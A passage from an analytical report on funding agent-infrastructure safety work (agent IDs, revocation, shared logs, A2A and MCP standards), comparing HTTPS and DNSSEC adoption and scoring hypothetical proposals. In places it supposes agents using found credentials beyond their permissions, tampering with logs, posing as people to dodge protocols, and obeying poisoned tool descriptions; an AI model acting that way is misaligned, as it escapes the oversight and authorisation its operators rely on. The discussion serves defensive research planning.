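The ratings for agent monitoring and multi-agent security deserve the most weight, because both areas were among the five on which respondents agreed most. These ratings are decent evidence that $10 million would buy measurable progress, but weaker evidence about a single $300,000 project, because $10 million is as much as the whole research fund of the 2026 joint call. The survey also closed a month before Google published A2A.

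### A later list that ranks cost-effectiveness

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, tried to measure cost-effectiveness directly. The work was led by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and RAND, a US research organisation. At a workshop, 14 experts rated the importance of possible projects. Seven others then rated the effort each would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts of a serious size. The formula was:

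cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project, so the formula gives every project an equal share of the credit. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. The results most relevant to agent infrastructure were:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
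|---|---|---|
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Organisations for sharing information and incidents | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Risk management framework for agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Technical standards for securing AI models | 32.50 | 0.54 |
| Recommendations on how to share incident reports | 32.50 | 0.59 |

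Permission frameworks, which would let people set and audit what agents may do to outside systems, came third for importance but near the bottom of the published scores for cost-effectiveness. Working backwards, effort multiplied by the number of projects comes to roughly 1,500 for permission frameworks and 60 for security standards. The score alone cannot show whether permission frameworks are hard to build or whether many groups are already building them. The chapter on them calls such work relatively nascent and expects early contributions to be particularly valuable, which would be odd if the field were already crowded. (The panels supplied the scores, while individual experts wrote the chapters.)

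A reviewer therefore shouldn't use 0.03 as a tractability estimate in V × T / R. The score already includes a penalty for existing work, so dividing by R would apply that penalty twice.

The rankings are also fragile. With at most 14 raters, one rater changing a score from 5 to 4 lowers an average by at least 6.4 points, which would move permission frameworks from third to fifth. Some of the people involved have a commercial interest in the results. Irregular sells security assessments, and one co-author helped found a company that sells tools for monitoring agents. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

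Of the two projects on incidents, the experts considered organisations for sharing them somewhat more important than recommendations on how to share them, but the recommendations scored about seven times higher for cost-effectiveness. Writing a recommendation takes far fewer resources than building an institution that rivals will trust with information about their failures. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports the same pattern across the list. Shared tools and practices tend to be the most cost-effective, while the most important projects tend to need large institutions or deep technical research.

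### Four stages between an idea and its effect

Most agent infrastructure has to pass through four stages before it makes anyone safer:

1. Technical result: somebody produces a design that works and survives attempts to break it.
2. Specification: a standards body, or whoever maintains the protocol, includes the design.
3. Adoption: enough companies build it into their products and switch it on.
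4. Enforcement: somebody turns away or penalises those who don't comply.

*The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar sequence for protecting AI companies' systems, in which research organisations define a problem, technical teams develop usable solutions, and industry standards or regulation then encourage adoption.

O'Brien and colleagues' tractability question covers little beyond the first stage, and they ask about importance on the assumption that people implement the solutions. Multiplying the two answers therefore leaves out the chance that a good result never gets used.

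An invented example shows how much this can matter. Project A is a fairly easy scheme for revoking agent IDs that no company has asked for. Project B is a much harder attempt to check private logs for signs of hijacking, and several large payment companies have promised to test whatever comes out of it. Each percentage is the chance of passing a stage, given success at the stages before it:

| Stage | Project A | Project B |
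|---|---|---|
| Technical result | 80% | 30% |
| Specification | 40% | 70% |
| Adoption | 30% | 60% |
| Enforcement | 50% | 70% |
| All four | 4.8% | 8.8% |

Project B is almost twice as likely to matter, even though it will probably fail technically. Project A should spend any additional money on adoption. Making its technical success certain would raise its overall chance of mattering only to 6%, while doubling the chance of adoption would raise it to 9.6%. Spending a few months finding two companies willing to use the scheme could help more than another year of research.

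Estimates like this tend to be too low. Every extra stage reduces the product, and people often forget that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. For example, a committee is more likely to approve a design that has survived serious attacks. The model also treats each stage as all or nothing, although a scheme that half the market adopts may still do a lot of good.

Some projects can skip stages. A company can install an oversight layer on its own systems without waiting for a specification. Someone looking for a serious flaw in A2A has to find one (say 60%), persuade the maintainers to fix it (80%) and rely on most users to update (70%), which gives about a 34% chance of success. That is seven times project A's chance, largely because A2A already has users.

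In the V × T / R formula, if solving the problem means that companies use the solution, T has to include the chances that it is specified, adopted and enforced. If it means only that a solution exists, V has to be smaller, because companies might not use it. Either definition works, as long as the reviewer counts adoption exactly once.

### Why HTTPS spread quickly and DNSSEC did not

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. It dates from the mid-1990s, but in 2015 only 30–45% of page visits in Google Chrome used it. By around 2020 the share had reached 95–99%, as Thompson, Acer and colleagues report in *HTTPS by default* (2025).

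The start was slow partly because site owners had to pay. Before 2015, getting a certificate was often expensive and mostly involved a complicated manual process, according to a talk by Let's Encrypt (2025), and many owners weren't convinced they needed one. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automatic. Its five initial sponsors were Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust, according to ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs it. IdenTrust, an established certificate company, also vouched for Let's Encrypt's certificates so that browsers would accept them. Squarespace and Shopify, which host sites for other businesses, later built the service into their products, so a single decision by either company could secure many sites.

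Browser makers also gave site owners a reason to adopt encryption by labelling unencrypted sites "Not Secure". It is hard to say how much each change contributed. Aas (2025), who helped build Let's Encrypt, writes in *A Note from our Executive Director* that it can't claim all the credit.

Strict enforcement came last. In October 2025, Google announced that a year later Chrome would start asking users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS. Thompson and colleagues say that widespread adoption made this step possible. At 40% adoption, the same rule would have constantly interrupted most people's browsing. Similarly, a hotel that turned away every agent without an ID today would lose most of the agents that bring it customers.

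DNSSEC protects the domain name system (DNS). The owner of a domain signs its address records, and a resolver, the server that looks up addresses for users, checks the signatures. The system's central directory, the root zone, has had signatures since 2010, according to Verisign, which runs the .com registry. Adoption has been much slower than for HTTPS:

| Technology and measure | Earlier | Later |
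|---|---|---|
| HTTPS: page visits in Chrome | 30–45% in 2015 | 95–99% around 2020 |
| DNSSEC: users whose resolvers check signatures | 22% in February 2020 | 36% in 2025 |
| DNSSEC: signed domains | 4.3% of .com in 2023 | 7% of all domains in 2025 |
| Routing security: routes with a valid authorisation | About 54% in February 2025 | 60.3% in early 2026 |

The DNSSEC figures come from CircleID (2023), a news site about internet infrastructure, and two pieces from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region: *DNSSEC validation revisited* (2020) and *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). According to CircleID, the share of users mostly reflects which resolver their internet provider chose, while the share of domains reflects what domain owners chose.

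Signatures help only when the domain's owner signs and the resolver checks. If signing and checking were unrelated and people visited all domains equally often, adoption rates of 36% and 7% would protect about 2.5% of lookups. The true figure could be quite different because visits are concentrated on popular sites, but the estimate shows how little protection two modest adoption rates can give. Agent IDs have the same weakness. Under similar assumptions, if 30% of agents carried an ID and 30% of shops checked for one, shops would check an agent's ID on only about 9% of visits.

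DNSSEC protects a domain's visitors, but the owner has to manage the cryptographic keys, and a mistake can make the site unreachable. Visitors can't see the protection, and browsers don't warn them when a domain is unsigned. Lewis (2024) writes in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* that the economics remained unfavourable even though registries offered financial incentives and free software was available. He suspects that the design also discouraged adoption.

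HTTPS started with a similar mismatch between who paid and who benefited, but sponsors covered much of the cost, hosting companies did much of the work, and browsers made it embarrassing for site owners not to adopt it. DNSSEC has had cheap tools but no such pressure from browsers.

DNSSEC's adoption may be low because domain owners have correctly judged that they don't need it. HTTPS already stops many attacks that rely on false addresses, because a fake site usually can't present a valid certificate. APNIC's *To DNSSEC or not?* (2023), an opinion piece, found no clear answer to whether owners should sign their domains. Low adoption of DNSSEC or agent infrastructure therefore doesn't prove that the market has failed.

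DNSSEC also shows that the need for approval can delay adoption of a working design for years. Engineers published a way to automate key updates in 2014, and the Swiss, Swedish and Czech registries are among those using automation successfully. But registries for general domains such as .com, which accounts for 42% of all domains, need approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. They were still waiting for it in February 2026, and more cryptographic research would not have shortened the delay.

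Routing security has done better than DNSSEC and worse than HTTPS. Networks publish signed statements of who may announce each block of addresses, and other networks reject announcements that don't match. The basic design dates from 2012, but signed statements did not cover a majority of routes for the older, more common type of address until 1 May 2024 (Madory and Snijders, 2024, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*). APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) gives the later figures. But progress can be sudden. Kentik, a network monitoring company, reported that China's coverage rose from 4% to 81%, mostly within weeks. A few large network operators can change a country's figures by themselves, whereas DNSSEC depends on millions of domain owners.

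Agent IDs could follow the HTTPS pattern if a free service issued them and a few large shops or payment companies played the role that browsers did. Pooled monitoring looks more like DNSSEC, because each company would pay to protect everybody else. Shared logs may be harder still, since the company that keeps a log may be producing evidence against itself. A project on logs is more tractable if it starts with someone who can require them, such as an insurer, a regulator or a large customer.

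### Strengthening protocols or replacing them

Lock-in occurs when a technology becomes hard to replace because so many people already rely on it. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects this to happen to agent protocols, which is why the 2026 joint call favours strengthening existing ones over building rivals.

Internet history mostly supports that choice. The protocol that routes traffic between networks has no built-in security, as APNIC notes, and operators have been adding protection to it without replacing it. HTTPS similarly wraps the web's original protocol in encryption. IPv6, by contrast, was meant to replace the internet's older addressing system, and APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024) cites it as an example of a technology long stuck in partial adoption. But DNSSEC was also an addition to an existing system, so adding to a protocol doesn't guarantee success.

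Replacing an agent protocol may be easier than replacing an internet one. Companies can update an agent's software in days, whereas network equipment may stay in place for years. An agent can also support two protocols at once, and coding agents can write much of the conversion software. But even if the software is easy to write, a company gains little from switching unless its partners switch too.

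The funders are therefore probably right about basic messaging, where a safer rival to A2A would have to win over more than 150 organisations that already have something that works. Their argument is weaker for tasks that have no established protocol, such as revoking authority across companies or sharing warnings about hijacked agents, because a new design wouldn't have to displace an existing one.

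When engineers strengthen a protocol, they usually have to make the new safeguard optional to avoid breaking existing software, and an attacker can then choose an agent or service that doesn't use it. An optional safeguard can still prevent accidents between companies that both want to avoid them, but it does much less against attackers until somebody makes it compulsory, and lock-in makes that change difficult.

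How long there is to make changes depends on the kind of change:

- Optional additions remain possible almost indefinitely. Engineers added DNSSEC to a system designed in the 1980s.
- Compulsory changes to A2A or MCP are already costly and become more so with every company that builds on them. The best time was probably before A2A reached version 1.0 in April 2026.
- The scope of new standards is being settled now. In July, IETF participants wanted a group on agent communication but rejected its proposed scope, so a short analysis could still influence what it covers. A two-year project would probably finish too late.

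Another year or two seems a reasonable guess for how long protocols for delegation and revocation between companies will stay open to change, but nobody has good data on how quickly agent protocols become entrenched.

A serious incident, like the 1987 stock market crash, could also reopen decisions that looked final. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to a US government request for information published in January 2026, describes a scenario in which companies keep adopting agents unchecked "until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction".

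A design that nobody wants yet may be worth more if a major breach could lead companies to adopt it. Suppose its chance of adoption is 5% in normal times and 40% after a major breach, and a reviewer puts the chance of such a breach while the design is still usable at 30%. Its overall chance of adoption is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40%, or 15.5%, about three times the figure for normal times. To get this benefit, the funder also has to pay somebody to keep the design tested and up to date, since companies responding to a breach are unlikely to wait for researchers to finish it.

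## Why governance groups and standards bodies do most of it

People at governance groups and universities wrote the main papers proposing agent infrastructure, and employees of identity, cloud and telecoms companies write many of the standards drafts. Alignment teams have done little of either, most likely because their training and conferences favour experiments on models. Commercial incentives mostly explain which kinds of infrastructure the companies build.

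### Who writes the papers and the drafts

Four papers from 2024 and January 2025 did much to define the subject. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* developed those ideas. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extended existing sign-in standards to agents.

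The standards drafts are narrower. The IETF's draft on agent authentication applies existing standards to agents. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) discusses how to give agents their own identities and credentials, and *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions so that agents can act for users.

| Document | Where the authors or presenters worked |
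|---|---|
| *Visibility into AI Agents*, January 2024 | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Mila, Harvard, Oxford, Cambridge, Toronto, Cooperative AI Foundation; one independent |
| *IDs for AI Systems*, June 2024 | GovAI, Mila, Toronto, Oxford, Cambridge, Cooperative AI Foundation |
| *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, January 2025 | GovAI, Harvard, Oxford, Cambridge, Australian National University, Johns Hopkins |
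| *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, January 2025 | MIT, Oxford, Harvard, Berkeley, Stanford, GovAI |
| IETF draft on agent authentication, July 2026 | Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI, Okta |
| Ni and Liu, February 2026 | Huawei |
| Liu and colleagues, July 2026 | Alibaba, Cisco, Okta |
| IETF proposal for a group on agent communication, July 2026 | Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco, Alibaba |

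Twenty-six people wrote the four papers. None of them listed an AI company as an affiliation, and the alignment teams of the large AI companies did not take part. Some machine-learning researchers were involved. Alan Chan, who worked on all four papers, listed Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal, among his affiliations on the first two, and David Krueger, who does alignment research, co-wrote those two.

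Volunteers write the IETF's drafts, usually on their employers' time, so the labour comes largely from companies, and it is slightly misleading to say that standards bodies do the work. The group writing the drafts is small, like the one behind the papers. Aaron Parecki of Okta co-wrote two of the drafts in the table, and Suresh Krishnan of Cisco co-wrote one and helped present the July proposal.

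The two groups barely overlap. Of the 26 authors, only MIT's Thomas Hardjono is named in the IETF's minutes of the July session. He asked whether the proposed framework would let people establish who owns an agent and is therefore legally liable for it, and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested. Choosing different documents would change the table somewhat, since researchers at Google and NVIDIA have also written about securing the systems around agents.

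### What the companies' safety researchers published

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The corrected version, from September 2024, covers 80 papers. (The IAPS web page for the review still gives the first version's count of 61, which was too low because of faulty code.) None of the 80 papers was about multi-agent safety, while 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations.

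The review probably missed some relevant work. Its search covered only papers that the companies linked to on their websites, or whose titles contained certain keywords and whose first author worked at one of the companies. It missed Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation among agents. Delaney and colleagues also point out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind were on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which suggests that the companies are more interested than the number of papers would imply.

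Arthur Conmy, commenting on a forum post about the review (Stein-Perlman 2024, *IAPS*), said that the review missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability papers. If it was equally likely to miss a multi-agent paper, it had a 25% chance of finding none if two existed, but only a 3% chance if five did. The miss rate for multi-agent work may be higher, because such papers often lack the usual safety keywords. The companies had probably published a few relevant papers, but multi-agent safety was still a minor topic for them.

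The review is even weaker evidence about agent infrastructure, because Delaney and colleagues excluded technical AI governance and research on the contexts in which AI systems operate. If OpenAI had published a paper on agent IDs in 2023, the review might well have left it out.

The review covers a period that ended more than two years ago, and some of its other findings quickly became outdated. It also found no papers on AI control, but by early 2025 Open Philanthropy had listed control evaluations as a priority research area. Interest in multi-agent safety has grown too. The 2025 Shallow Review of technical AI safety added a section called "Multi-agent First", Anthropic has tested how Claude agents with conflicting goals behave, and Google DeepMind researchers have proposed controlled markets for agents.

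### Research before and after deployment

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined a broader set of papers, including research on AI systems already in use. It found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Five companies contributed to 383 of these safety and reliability papers, and six American universities contributed to 795. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Even among papers on testing and evaluation, only about 15–35% dealt substantively with systems in use.

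Papers on high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, made up 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. Like agent infrastructure, these topics involve what happens after release. Only four papers in the whole dataset dealt with moderation and filtering, which are among the existing methods most similar to an oversight layer.

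Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a focus on existential risk. Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, because universities don't sell AI products and their share was only slightly higher. Another part of the reason may be that outside researchers can't get the logs of how people use AI systems. The companies hold these logs, and Strauss and colleagues note that publishing them could expose a company to lawsuits.

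More recent counts show rapid growth in safety research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how the field treats racial harm, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from about 35 papers to about 1,300. *Brainrot* (2026) reports more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025 at a similar set of conferences, about 12% of the total, with "information hazards" the most common topic. The two shares for 2025 probably differ mostly because the studies defined safety differently, with Silva's definition centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk.

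Neither study was designed to measure work on agent infrastructure, but they show that a shortage of safety researchers is a less convincing explanation than it was in 2020. If 1% of the 1,300 papers in Silva's count for 2025 had been about infrastructure, that would have been 13 papers, more than three times the four that defined the subject.

### Product teams built the protocols

Anthropic and Google created the two leading agent protocols, but the people responsible were mostly building products, and neither protocol came out of an alignment team. The protocols therefore only seem to contradict the idea that AI companies leave this work to others. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, two engineers at Anthropic, started MCP to make it easier to connect Claude to developers' other tools. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, launched A2A.

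The payment protocols have similar origins. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to a particular transaction. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe made a protocol for agents to check out at online shops, and Visa made one that authenticates agents to merchants. Each company profits if agents can buy things safely. Outside researchers later added protection to Google's protocol against reusing an authorisation when many requests arrive at once.

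OpenAI also takes part in standards work. Its employee Nick Steele co-authored the March 2026 version of the IETF draft on agent authentication. The draft lists his employer but not his team, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's alignment researchers contribute to identity standards.

Google DeepMind's role in the 2026 joint call is better evidence of interest from safety researchers, because the call is explicitly about multi-agent safety. But funding outsiders is different from doing the work, and it may even mean the company thinks universities and non-profits are better placed to do it.

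### Companies do publish research that helps competitors

Companies are reluctant to pay for benefits that competitors would share, and this explains fairly well which kinds of infrastructure they build and which they neglect. Anthropic, for example, could justify giving MCP away because every tool that supports it makes Claude more useful.

But this doesn't explain what alignment teams do. The companies published 19 interpretability papers in the period that Delaney and colleagues studied, and competitors can read them for free. A company that accepts this could also let a few researchers work on shared logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes research on managing risk as often an area of mutual interest among competitors.

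Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies have less to gain in reputation from preventing harm that several companies' agents cause together, because people may not know whom to blame. The blame is clearer when one company's model causes the harm. Good attribution would remove some of the uncertainty, so a company might welcome IDs for other companies' agents but be less enthusiastic about logs that implicate its own.

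Delaney and colleagues also mention that working together can be difficult because of antitrust concerns, trade secrets and the effort of coordinating people at different companies. But they add that the law often allows competitors to cooperate on standards, and that the Frontier Model Forum already exists to help AI companies cooperate on safety. Legal risk may slow joint monitoring, but it is not a good reason to avoid public standards meetings.

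### Training and publishing habits

Alignment researchers do work on infrastructure when it involves experiments on models, as we would expect if their training keeps them away from protocols. Machine-learning researchers have measured how often models obey poisoned tool descriptions and what happens when agents have conflicting goals. They appear much less often among those who write credential formats, where the table lists mostly identity and networking companies.

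The language barrier works in both directions. Several people at the July session asked the organisers to define "AI agent", and Brian Trammell warned that "context propagation", a term others had proposed for the group's main task, would confuse AI researchers. IETF engineers use it to mean passing information about a task from one system to the next, but machine-learning researchers usually use "context" to mean the text that a model can see.

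Publishing habits reinforce the effect of training. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores. A new log format has no obvious score, because its success depends on whether companies adopt it. Adoption may take years, and a doctoral student may need three papers before then. Safety papers also rarely discuss what happens outside the model. 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers.

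*Visibility into AI Agents* appeared at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. According to Silva's figures, FAccT accepted 167 papers in 2024 and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 4,034. A researcher who follows only NeurIPS could easily have missed the paper.

The communities behind these conferences are fairly separate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) classified 6,442 papers by their keywords and found that only 9.5% used terms from both fields. That method somewhat exaggerates the divide, because a paper that matches only one keyword automatically counts as single-field.

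Machine-learning conferences don't exclude work on agent infrastructure. ICML, another leading conference, published a version of the delegation paper by South and colleagues in 2025, but in its track for position papers, which argue for a view and don't have to report experiments. This is better evidence that such work doesn't fit the usual format than that reviewers are hostile to it, since nobody knows how many infrastructure papers reviewers have rejected or how many researchers chose not to write one.

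### Getting other companies to agree

A researcher can publish a better training method without asking anyone, but a protocol needs other people to use it. The July session shows how hard it can be to persuade them. The proposers wanted a new layer to manage sessions, meaning long exchanges that agents can pause, change and resume. One participant pointed out that the next version of MCP would remove sessions from the protocol. Another asked why the people behind MCP and A2A, which already handled sessions and context at scale, would rebuild their systems on something new.

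The chairs of the IETF session explained that the proposed group could refer to the Linux Foundation's work on A2A and MCP and coordinate with it, but could not direct it. Someone from MCP suggested a change to the draft charter, and one of the proposers took this as a sign of willingness to cooperate.

Much of the specification work happens in standards bodies because it requires agreement. That requirement doesn't explain why alignment researchers stay away, since anybody can submit an IETF draft or join a mailing list. Researchers also don't need anyone's agreement to attack an existing protocol or test an oversight layer inside their own company.

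### Threat models and grant categories

Researchers who worry most about a model with hidden goals have good reason to study the model. *Visibility into AI Agents* instead describes five risks: malicious use, overreliance, slow and diffuse harm, failures among many agents, and agents that create further agents. None of them requires an agent to have goals of its own. This fits the idea that people choose their work according to their threat model.

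The two groups' threat models overlap, however. GovAI and the Cooperative AI Foundation also worry about extreme risks from AI. Chan and colleagues consider oversight layers and rollbacks most useful against misuse and misalignment, and communication protocols and commitment devices most useful against failures of cooperation. A researcher who cares only about misalignment could reasonably skip A2A but would still have reason to work on oversight layers.

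Grant categories don't explain how the field began. The AI Safety Fund's December 2024 call came after the first two papers and only weeks before the other two. Its reading list included *IDs for AI Systems*, so in this case the research influenced the funder.

Funding may matter more for who joins later. Machine-learning researchers need to pay for computing power and students, and few funding calls before 2026 would have covered a large project on agent protocols. If a lack of funding was holding them back, the 2026 joint call should attract applicants who have never worked on infrastructure. Once the funders announce their awards, readers can check this against the winners' earlier publications.

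### What alignment researchers could contribute

Standards groups usually write rules for participants who intend to follow them. *WG Action*, the notice that set up the IETF's Web Bot Auth group, excludes topics including bots' reputations, connections between agents, and ways to tell "non-participating bots from non-bot clients". Detecting an agent that pretends to be a person is therefore outside the group's scope. The limit is sensible for a group that wants to finish its work, but this is the kind of agent that alignment researchers worry about.

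The proposed group on agent communication would also have left out the security of agents' behaviour, but Altanai Bisht argued that its protocol could at least carry signals that help applications detect fake calls or synthetic media. To choose those signals well, the group would need to know how agents misbehave and what traces they leave, and protocol engineers have no special knowledge of this. METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous behaviour in models, investigated the agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face. People with that experience could tell the group which records were missing.

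They could also test a draft before companies adopt it. For example, a team could build a mock booking system that follows the draft's rules, give an agent a task that its own credential doesn't permit, and leave another agent's credential where the agent can find it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent uses the other credential in 12 of 200 runs, or 6%. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 creates a similar situation, there would be about six unauthorised uses a day. The group writing the draft could then decide whether to make tying credentials to particular machines compulsory. An alignment team could easily run this experiment.

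Such tests would take little of the field's time. If five alignment researchers each spent a tenth of their time on them, they would add the equivalent of half a full-time worker to the roughly seven that the volunteers in Vienna might provide.

### What protocol specialists do better

Alignment researchers would probably write worse specifications than protocol engineers, who know which ideas have failed before. In July, protocol engineers questioned the new proposal. Richard Barnes suggested that applications should solve the problem, since several core internet protocols don't support pausing and resuming. Mark Nottingham asked why building the feature into a protocol would be better than managing it at each end. Eliot Lear recalled an earlier IETF framework that arguably nobody deployed.

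Trammell pointed out that trace IDs work in closed environments but not in open ones, which is a problem for accident investigations. Someone who knows trace IDs only from inside an AI company might assume they work equally well between parties that don't know each other.

Leaving specifications to these specialists also lets alignment researchers keep working on problems that few other people can solve, but it gives vendors a strong influence on the result. The draft on agent authentication has six authors, four of whom work for companies that sell identity or security products, and it recommends extending standards that such products already use. The recommendation may well be correct, and NIST favours a similar approach, but those companies would benefit from it even if it were wrong.

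In July, Stephen Farrell suggested that the IETF wait for a proof of concept before standardising how agents pass on authorisation. That would suit a joint project, in which protocol engineers could build a working version while alignment researchers try to get capable models to break it. The engineers would know whether other companies could implement the design, and the alignment researchers would know whether the models had tried hard enough for the test to be informative.

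## Scoring three proposals and finding what would change their rank

Suppose a funder with $500,000 to spend receives three proposals on agent infrastructure and one on alignment. The proposals are hypothetical, and every number in their scores is illustrative.

The score is V × T × A / R, the usual formula with adoption separated from tractability so that a reviewer counts it exactly once:

- V is the percentage of all expected harm from AI agents that a complete solution would prevent if companies used it.
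- T is the percentage of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve.
- A is the percentage chance that companies adopt the result.
- R is the relevant pool in millions of dollars, meaning past spending plus what others will spend over the next three years without the grant.

V depends on the threat model. The baseline attributes 40% of expected harm to deliberately misaligned agents and 20% each to misuse, accidents and failures among many agents. This is a middle position, since some reviewers would put deliberate misalignment at 10% and others at 90%.

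### Four ways to spend $500,000

A university team wants to guarantee that when a user withdraws an agent's authority, every copy of the agent loses it, including copies working at other companies. This is technically deep security research. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a controller cancels a task and revokes its token, and the program exits. But another company's queue has already accepted a message from the agent, so a worker there can still act on it. Shutting down the worker would be wrong if it also serves someone whose authority is still valid. The paper's solution makes each service install a barrier against the withdrawn authority, and it also accounts for messages in transit. In the paper's tests, late actions got through when the controller only cancelled the task or only withdrew authority at the source, but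 the barriers stopped them.

- Importance: 4% of the harm from misuse, accidents and failures among many agents, because revocation helps only after somebody notices a problem. The figure for deliberate misalignment is 2%, because such an agent would look for services that don't check.
- Tractability: 10%. Zhu and Wang have made progress where services cooperate, but their method can't confirm that a service has stopped if it reveals nothing about its pending work.
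- Pool: $10 million, which would pay for five research groups at $500,000 each and 30 years of company engineers' time at $250,000 a year. Several teams are already active. For example, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that keeps a shared agent available while at least one independent authorisation remains valid.
- Adoption: 15%, because many services would have to install the barriers. Web Bot Auth, the protocol that some agents already use to sign their requests to websites, has no revocation at all, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. An operator can only remove a compromised key from its public directory and wait for each website to refresh its copy.

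A second group wants to design a shared log format for reconstructing incidents across companies, and to test it on staged incidents. This is mostly standards work with some research, and its technical depth is moderate.

- Importance: 8% for accidents and 5% for failures among many agents, where the companies involved usually want to know what happened. It is 2% for misuse, because criminals can run agents that keep no logs, and 1% for deliberate misalignment, because the agent could tamper with the record or stay inside one company.
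- Tractability: 15%, because engineers already know how to store logs securely and link their entries.
- Pool: $20 million, or about 80 engineer-years. This counts only the part of the work at standards bodies and vendors that would help investigators combine several companies' logs.
- Adoption: 20%, because a log can incriminate the company that keeps it.

The third proposal would pay two engineers for a year to press for safety requirements in standards groups, such as a compulsory field showing who authorised an agent. This is policy implementation if a requirement already exists and otherwise advocacy, and it needs little new technical work. It may be hard to fund as research. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call prohibits lobbying and efforts to influence legislation. That may not apply to standards committees, since they aren't legislatures, but an applicant would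 be wise to ask first.

- Importance: 5% for misuse, 6% for accidents and 7% for failures among many agents, because a compulsory field affects every agent that uses the protocol. It is 1% for deliberate misalignment, because an agent can avoid the protocol by posing as a person.
- Tractability: 10%, which already includes the chance that a committee refuses what the engineers ask for.
- Pool: $20 million, again about 80 engineer-years, for safety work across all the groups that write agent standards.
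- Adoption: 40%. Companies that follow a standard usually build its compulsory parts, but they may not turn away agents that leave the field blank.

The alignment project would train a model to stop and ask when it cannot finish a task within its permissions. The project is alignment research in the narrow sense and is technically deep.

- Importance: 15% for accidents, 5% for failures among many agents and 20% for deliberate misalignment. It is zero for misuse, because a criminal can simply grant the permissions.
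- Tractability: 5%, because nobody has a reliable way to distinguish a lasting change in a model from good behaviour during tests. The number of people already working on this doesn't affect T, because R accounts for it.
- Pool: $100 million, the part of past and expected alignment spending that concerns models exceeding their authority.
- Adoption: 60%, because a developer can use the method without anyone else's agreement, but might not if it makes the model less useful.

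| Illustrative inputs | Revocation | Shared logs | Standards engineers | Alignment project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from misuse prevented | 4% | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Harm from accidents prevented | 4% | 8% | 6% | 15% |
| Harm from failures among many agents prevented | 4% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Harm from deliberate misalignment prevented | 2% | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| V, weighted | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
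| T | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| A | 15 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| R | 10 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Score | 48 | 51 | 80 | 36 |
| Rank | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

For revocation, V is 0.2 × (4 + 4 + 4) + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2, and the score is 3.2 × 10 × 15 / 10 = 48. The alignment project is at least three times as important as any other proposal but comes last, mainly because so much money already goes to its problem.

These scores only weakly support the ranking. Suppose each of the four inputs is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent. The ratio between two scores would then typically be wrong by a factor of about seven, but the highest score is only 2.2 times the lowest. The alignment project would have about a one in three chance of actually being better than the engineers.

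The formula fits the engineers' proposal least well, because it assumes smooth returns, whereas a committee either accepts a clause or rejects it. But their score can be converted into a claim that somebody can check. If doubling the pool solves 10% of the problem, adding $500,000 to $20 million solves about 0.36%. If one compulsory clause in a major protocol would solve a tenth of the problem, the score corresponds to a 3.6% chance that the engineers win a clause that would otherwise have failed. People who have served on such committees can judge whether that is realistic for two people working full time. If the chance is below about 2.3%, the engineers lose first place, and if it is 10%, they score more than four times as much as the next-best proposal.

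### Which changes reverse the order

The weight on deliberate misalignment matters most for the comparison between infrastructure and alignment. The remaining weight is split equally in each row:

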